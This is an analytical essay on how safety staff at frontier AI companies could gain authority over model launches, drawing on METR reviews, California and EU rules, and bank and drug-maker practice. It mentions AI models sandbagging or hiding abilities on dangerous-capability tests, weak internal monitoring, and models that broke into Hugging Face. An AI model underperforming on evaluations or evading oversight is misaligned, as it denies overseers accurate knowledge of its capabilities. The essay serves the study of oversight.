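METR has examined Anthropic's reasoning more closely than most outsiders can, because the company gave it unpublished material. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response (METR, 2026). Outside criticism had apparently led the company to change its stated argument, though not necessarily how it handled a model.

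METR's second review, published in October, covered the risk that Anthropic's models would behave dangerously in high-stakes settings. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed without them. The review therefore gives little reason to believe that the risk is low because of safety staff, and METR's main reason for thinking it low will weaken as the models improve.

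The review is also the best check so far on Anthropic's own account, because METR saw private evidence and then published an unflattering opinion. But it does not show who wins disputes inside the company. METR examined the argument for a conclusion about models, and staff may write a weak report because managers overrule them or because they lack time, data or good methods.

Companies decide how much outside reviewers can see. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot study of AI agents used inside their companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote that, with stated exceptions, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In November OpenAI went further and began placing assessors from four organizations, including METR, in a secure area on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes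 rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees.

Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An assessor may also hesitate to publish a harsh finding if the company could respond by ending the assessor's access. Bank examiners do not have this problem because they have a legal right of access.

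### Duties under California and EU law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

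The law gives safety staff no veto, and $1 million is a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing. Inside a company, the law is probably most useful because it turns a voluntary policy into a legal duty. A safety researcher who sees a product team skip a required test can now point out that the company would be breaking the law. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks from retaliation if they report certain dangers or violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These protections go beyond anything in the New York cybersecurity rule's section on the CISO, but they do not cover every disagreement about whether a model is safe enough.

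The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about authority. The code is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and all three companies have signed it. It calls for clear responsibility at several levels, including board oversight, executive ownership, and separate monitoring and assurance. A company can satisfy this part by, among other things, giving the monitoring role to an executive who does not also run research or product development. A chief science officer who is also the main safety officer does not appear to fit that description, so a company with this arrangement would need someone else in the monitoring role.

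The code also expects management to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Leike's team had nothing comparable to cite in 2023. "Enough" is open to argument, as "adequate" was for bank compliance budgets. Safety staff will benefit only if European officials ask how much computing power the staff requested and received. At OpenAI, the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for EU purposes, although the company presumably makes most decisions about training in the United States.

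On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. The state has not yet had to prove this. If the case goes forward, the state's lawyers can demand internal messages, which might show for the first time who warned of the danger and how managers replied. The suit gives safety staff a current example to cite when asking for stronger containment, but it could also make them more careful about what they write down, as the SolarWinds case may have done among security chiefs.

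## Which tactics would work in AI companies

AI safety staff could try all ten tactics, but several depended on conditions that AI companies may not meet. Nobody has compared AI companies that used a tactic with those that did not, so most of the judgments here are inferences from drug makers, banks and security departments.

### Five conditions that helped elsewhere

A quality unit can reject a batch of cough syrup because a laboratory can compare it with a written specification. Tests of AI models for dangerous abilities are easier to dispute, as *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains. A company may never test for a particular ability, and its test results may not carry over to real use. The people who run the tests often built the model, and a deceptive model could hide what it can do. It is easier to check whether staff followed procedures, such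 as running every required test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that call for halting development or release if safeguards are insufficient, but colleagues can argue for weeks about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

A drug batch has one release point, but an AI model can do harm before any release, as the models that broke into Hugging Face did. A company can add checkpoints before large training runs and before internal use, though each one needs reviewers. Even then, the essay *The Factory Gate Fallacy* argues, people outside the security team make thousands of decisions that affect safety, so companies should involve people with safety judgment well before the product is finished.

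AI companies, unlike banks, mostly choose who inspects them. In September 2026, Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place independent watchdogs inside AI companies, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Their agreement is weaker than a legal right of entry. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes whether a company follows its safety framework from whether the framework is good enough. A reviewer who checks only whether the company follows its framework could approve a company with weak rules. Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, wants independent scientific panels to review models as the FDA reviews drugs, and complains that chief executives with enormous financial conflicts of interest now make release decisions.

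Penalties for AI companies are small compared with the revenue at stake. If a new model brings in $10 million a day, California's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation equals 2.4 hours of sales. By contrast, a foreign drug plant can lose access to the whole US market, and TD Bank lost the right to grow.

Competing AI companies share some duties under California law and the EU's code of practice, but neither requires a company to wait when its competitors do. In Bouvard and Lee's model, firms in that position can all end up dropping their checks. Anthropic seems to recognize the problem. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company wants itself and its competitors to plan how they would slow down together if AI starts to create the next generation of models. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta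 later asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

AI safety staff have an advantage that few compliance officers had. They often do research the company values, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Few people can do this research, so the company has reason to worry about losing them.

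### An ambiguous test result under three arrangements

Suppose an AI company plans to launch a model on Tuesday. Its rules require stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least half of 20 simulated break-ins. The model completes eight. A model with a true success rate of one half would complete eight or fewer about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the true rate is below half. A tester also suspects that the model was holding back, because it gave up early in three of its failed attempts. Had it completed those three, it would have scored 11 and required the safeguards. Adding them would take six weeks and cost $90 million in lost sales.

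If the company has a veto like a drug maker's, the head of safety decides whether to launch. The head of product points out that the model passed, since eight is less than ten. The head of safety holds the model anyway, just as a quality unit can hold a batch while the firm investigates an unexplained discrepancy. She orders 100 new simulated break-ins and commits in advance to counting them all, so that nobody can stop at a convenient score. If the true rate were one half, the model would score 40 or lower only about 3 percent of the time. More tests may not settle whether the model is holding back, and she may have to judge that without proof. Meanwhile, 2,000 employees keep using the model, because her veto covers only launches.

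If safety staff may only challenge the decision, as the second line does at many banks, the head of product decides. The head of safety writes that the result is unreliable and asks for the 100 extra tests. The head of product replies that the model met the company's standard. The head of safety can take the disagreement to the chief executive, and under rules like those for the largest US banks, the directors would also be told. Any of them could stop the launch, but they would have to act by Tuesday.

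With a signed risk acceptance, the chief executive decides, because the possible loss is too large for the head of product to accept. The head of safety signs only to confirm that the form describes the results and doubts accurately. The form also needs an estimate of the harm, which is difficult to make. Suppose a serious attack using the model would cost $2 billion. If launching without the safeguards adds a one in 1,000 chance of such an attack, the expected loss is $2 million, and the launch looks sensible beside $90 million in sales. If it adds a one in 20 chance, the expected loss is $100 million, and the company should wait. The tests can't show which probability is closer to the truth. The victims, who don't sign the form, would also bear most of the loss.

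| | Veto | Second-line challenge | Signed risk acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Head of safety | Head of product | Chief executive |
| Who can overrule | Nobody directly, but the chief executive can replace her and the board can change the threshold | Chief executive or board, if they act in time | Board |
| If nobody acts by Tuesday | The model stays unreleased | The model launches | Depends on what the policy says about an unsigned form |
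| What record remains | The hold, its reasons and every test result | Her objection, and his reply if the company requires one | A signed estimate with conditions and an expiry date |

The biggest practical difference between a veto and a challenge is that a veto makes the product team wait until a dispute is resolved, whereas a challenge makes the safety staff hurry to resolve it. When a result is ambiguous, this difference may matter more than who has the better argument.

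### The ten tactics in turn

A legal mandate works best when it applies to every competitor and outsiders can check compliance. Existing AI laws require safety frameworks and incident reports, which outsiders can check, but they don't require a safety department with the power to reject a model. A law that only created a head of safety might achieve as little as the rules that made banks set up risk committees. The tactic would work in AI companies if the law gave safety staff a specific power, such as the right to hold a model until they finish the required tests. The best objection is that tests written into law would soon be out of date. The drug rule avoids this problem by letting each firm write its own specifications and giving the quality unit the right to approve or reject them.

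A release veto requires a standard to judge by and a point at which reviewers can refuse. AI companies have several such points, but their standards are disputed. Managers would probably try to weaken the standard by raising a threshold or calling a result minor, or send reviewers more work than they could examine. The veto would work in AI companies if it also covered internal use and large training runs, and if reviewers could refuse because evidence was missing. Opponents can argue that if a careful company waits six weeks and a careless one does not, customers may move to the more dangerous model. This objection is serious until the same rule binds both companies, though it applies less to internal use.

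A reporting line to the board would work in AI companies with little change, because it needs only directors who will listen and can act. OpenAI's history suggests how it could fail. In 2023 its directors fired Altman, who they reportedly felt had withheld important information. Schuett recounts that directors then had to resign after criticism inside the company and a public outcry. They had the formal authority to fire him but could not make the decision hold. Warning the board can still be useful when employees side with the chief executive, because most warnings require much less of directors than dismissing him, such as approving a bigger testing budget.

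Higher rank, pay and budgets help only if the executives who want a launch cannot take them away. Pay is hard to protect because safety staff may own shares in the company. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote, "I would burn my equity to the ground" for a slightly better chance of surviving AI, but a company cannot count on everyone feeling that way. A senior risk officer may also make business decisions instead of checking them independently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 75 percent for having an executive risk officer, but found it unclear which of these the officer does. Larger budgets would work in AI companies if they include a fixed share of each year's computing power. Safety staff have good reason to ask for that share before higher rank, because the bank studies disagree about whether a risk chief's rank reduces losses.

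Personal liability needs a clear violation and a person with the power to prevent it. A court can decide whether a drug was adulterated, but it would struggle to decide how much testing of an AI model is enough. The threat of liability might also discourage written warnings, as with security chiefs. Broad personal liability would therefore not work yet in AI companies, but there is a good argument for liability limited to deception. Courts already know how to recognize a false statement, and executives who could be prosecuted for one would listen more closely to their safety staff. This liability should preferably fall on the executive who approves the launch.

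Written risk acceptance suits harms that the company can estimate and would mostly pay for itself, such as a day's outage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports that some developers are exploring ways to turn tests of safeguards into estimates of the remaining risk, which would make risk acceptance forms more useful. For catastrophic risks, the tactic would work only if the company changed it, for example by requiring the board's signature and setting a level of risk that nobody may accept. Otherwise executives will probably renew the forms out of habit. A signed form at least records who made a reckless decision, though critics could say it also makes the decision look respectable.

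Safety staff can use outside pressure only if the outsiders know what to ask for and can impose consequences when the company refuses. AI companies have such outsiders, including business customers, European officials and evaluators such as METR, whose criticism apparently led Anthropic to change one of its published arguments. The tactic would work there, but as in information security, the company may fix only what outsiders ask about. Because companies can shut out an evaluator they dislike, safety staff would do better to rely on customers and regulators for demands that the company must not be able to escape.

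Toolmaking works only if managers use the measurement in decisions they already have to make. It would work in AI companies because they rely on test scores. OpenAI's rules, for example, required stronger protections for its Astra model once tests put it at the highest danger level. The tactic could still fail as it did at Fraser Bank, where risk staff took responsibility only for what they could measure. A more serious problem is that a precise score can hide how little anyone understands about a model. Safety staff can reduce this danger by reporting the doubts alongside the score, as the tester did when the model gave up early.

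Helping revenue units and building relationships with them would also work in AI companies, since safety researchers can fix problems that product teams want fixed. This takes only regular contact and enough time. The likely failure is that safety researchers spend all their time helping with the product and nobody examines the dangers. Some bank risk chiefs may have become popular by helping traders take more risk, and safety staff could win popularity the same way without noticing. Bank E kept its helpful risk officers useful by also requiring their signature on every deal.

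Safety staff can use a crisis to gain authority if it is frightening enough to change minds and small enough for the company to survive. OpenAI had one in July 2026 and has since added reviews before training and internal use. The tactic works in AI companies, and staff who have written their proposals beforehand will get more from it, because attention fades after a crisis. The strongest objection is that the first crisis might be a catastrophe, so safety staff have reason to ask for powers before a crisis as well as during one.

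The table marks a judgment as "partly observed" if events at AI companies give it some support.

| Tactic | Condition it needs | Met in AI companies? | Likely failure | Judgment | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Checkable duty that binds competitors | Partly | A post without power | Transfers if changed | Inference |
| Release veto | Clear standard and release point | Partly | Managers move the threshold | Transfers if changed | Inference |
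| Reporting line to the board | Directors who listen and can act | Mostly | Directors cannot make a decision hold | Transfers | Inference |
| Rank, pay and budget | Protection from executives who want a launch | Rarely | Computing power falls behind | Transfers if changed | Inference |
| Personal liability | Clear violation and power to prevent it | Only for deception | Fewer written warnings | Does not transfer yet | Inference |
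| Written risk acceptance | Harm the signer can estimate | Only for smaller harms | Routine renewal | Transfers if changed | Inference |
| Leverage from outsiders | Outsiders who can make refusal expensive | Partly | Fixes only what outsiders ask about | Transfers | Partly observed |
| Toolmaking | Managers who use the measurement | Yes | Neglect of what nobody can measure | Transfers | Partly observed |
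| Service and relationships | Regular contact and enough time | Often | Helping replaces checking | Transfers | Inference |
| Use of a crisis | A frightening but survivable event | Yes, in 2026 | Attention fades | Transfers | Partly observed |

### The threat to leave

A bank can usually replace a compliance officer who threatens to resign. An AI company may find it much harder to replace a leading safety researcher, but losing one still costs far less than delaying a launch. If losing a researcher costs $5 million and waiting six weeks costs $90 million, 19 researchers would have to threaten to leave before waiting became cheaper. A threat therefore works better when many people make it together and ask for something specific. Staff acted collectively after Altman's dismissal, though their pressure helped the chief executive against the board.

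Leaving also hurts the people who stay. The most worried employees are the most likely to go, so each departure may make the company a little less cautious. If those who leave join a competitor, they may only move the problem to another company.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 avoided part of this difficulty. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that prominent employees who had stayed at the company agreed in public that the race between AI companies could end in catastrophe. Coxon could speak freely, while they kept their access and jobs. His post had more than 170 million views within about ten days, according to Slashdot. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how chief executives of leading AI companies called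 for a slowdown that same week. They may have had reasons other than the resignation, and calling for a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

This leverage may not last. AI staff told CNN they feared losing bargaining power as models learn to do research, and one researcher who had recently left a top company expected models to replace many of them. If so, safety staff should use their scarcity now to secure lasting powers, such as a fixed share of computing power or a written right to stop a training run. Threatening to resign would work well in AI companies as a way to win such powers, but it is a poor substitute for them because a researcher can resign only once, while a reviewer can use a veto repeatedly.

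### Schuett's proposals and the replies

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has written the fullest proposals for bringing the banks' structures into AI companies. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), he puts research leads and product managers in the first line, under the executive in charge of research or product development. He advises against splitting that responsibility between two executives, which can dilute it. Risk, legal and compliance staff form the second line, and an internal audit team that reports to the board forms the third.

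He thinks companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics and policy teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. This advice is hard to follow because few lawyers or risk managers could judge whether a model had deliberately underperformed on a test, whereas a bank's credit officer can recalculate a borrower's ability to pay. Without safety researchers, the second line would lack the skills it needs, a problem that weakened it at many banks. A company could instead keep the researchers who build safeguards in the first line and move those who test models to the second, so that nobody checks their own work.

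Schuett acknowledges that he found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines reduce risk, and his argument rests mostly on plausibility. There is some research on internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit. Managers' perceptions are a weak measure, since an audit might reassure them without reducing risk.

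His later article therefore makes a narrower case, for internal audit. Auditors could check whether a company's tests are reliable and whether it follows its own safety framework. They could also tell directors how far to trust the executives' reports, and give whistleblowers someone to approach. Schuett accepts that auditors would slow decisions down, that senior managers might gain informal influence over them, and that few people know both AI and auditing. He doesn't want to rely on companies to adopt the idea voluntarily and expects regulation to be necessary eventually.

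In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write that auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or the way the company makes decisions. Audits of decision-making cost the least and stay current the longest, but they can miss technical failures like the unpatched flaw at Equifax. Gomez and colleagues favor an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and can keep the most sensitive material inside the company.

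Timing is a problem for any such plan. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major new models, so about three would come out between annual audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to half the time between models. An audit can show directors that the company skipped a test, but it will often come too late to delay the model's release, so it complements a veto but can't replace one.

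A deeper criticism is that auditors would be checking compliance with inadequate frameworks. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute that warns about advanced AI, argues that AI companies' frameworks fall short of even basic risk management standards in mature industries. To run a nuclear plant legally, for example, an operator must deeply understand the underlying mechanisms. If MIRI is right, an auditor who confirmed that a company follows its framework might give the directors false comfort. This is a strong reason to audit the framework as well as compliance with it. The criticism applies more to the frameworks than to auditors, who could at least report that nobody can yet meet a stricter standard.

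### Whether a safety department lets product teams disown risk

Interviews with AI product teams support a complaint familiar from drug makers and banks, that a separate department lets everyone else stop worrying about risk. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) reports that some product managers had done little about responsible AI because they believed other teams were doing it, especially at larger and more specialized companies. One said of a tool's approval, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues". Their inaction matters because product managers have a lot of influence over how AI gets into products.

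Separation also makes it harder for specialists to do their jobs. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), interviewees described compliance teams that had little contact with operations and could not oversee them effectively. Some colleagues considered compliance an administrative distraction. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) points out that staff who work apart from engineers may be unable to understand or change a system's design, and that the engineers may never hear what those staff discuss.

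Teams often build products on AI models that another team made. If the model works badly for disabled users, the product team can blame the model's makers, who may not know how the product uses it. Interviewees in *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) described disputes over whether the product team or a central accessibility budget should pay for the repair. A dangerous ability could similarly go unaddressed if the model's makers expect each product team to add safeguards and each product team assumes the model already has them.

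These interviews are good evidence that people disown risk, but weaker evidence that safety departments cause them to. The product managers lacked clear guidance about their own duties and might have ignored the risk even if no other team had existed. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), an experiment with teams of AI agents, separates the two explanations a little. In a task about sepsis, naming one agent as safety lead raised the team's safety score by 26 percentage points. About three-quarters of this gain came because the team was more likely to test for a problem, discover it and fix it. Giving the team a safety document raised the score by 15 points, but hardly any of that gain came through those three steps.

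The experiment used AI agents, which have no careers to protect, so its result may not apply to people. Its safety lead was also part of the team, unlike a safety department. The experiment is therefore most encouraging for an arrangement in which each product team has a named person who must look for dangers, and a separate department can still stop the work. The practitioners interviewed for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* wanted something similar, with accountability spread across teams and built into their ordinary work.

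The product team shouldn't be left to handle every risk alone. It can see when a chatbot gives bad advice, and it will lose customers if it does nothing. It has much less reason to look for a model ability that might help a stranger attack a hospital two years from now. Bank lending units likewise had less reason to look for risks when the losses would fall on the rest of the bank.

A company can keep product teams responsible by making them produce the evidence. For example, it could require the head of product to present the results of the 20 simulated break-ins, explain the three early failures and sign the launch request before the head of safety looks at it. It could also record who first found each serious problem. If product teams used to find half of them and now find almost none, they have probably started leaving the search to the safety department.
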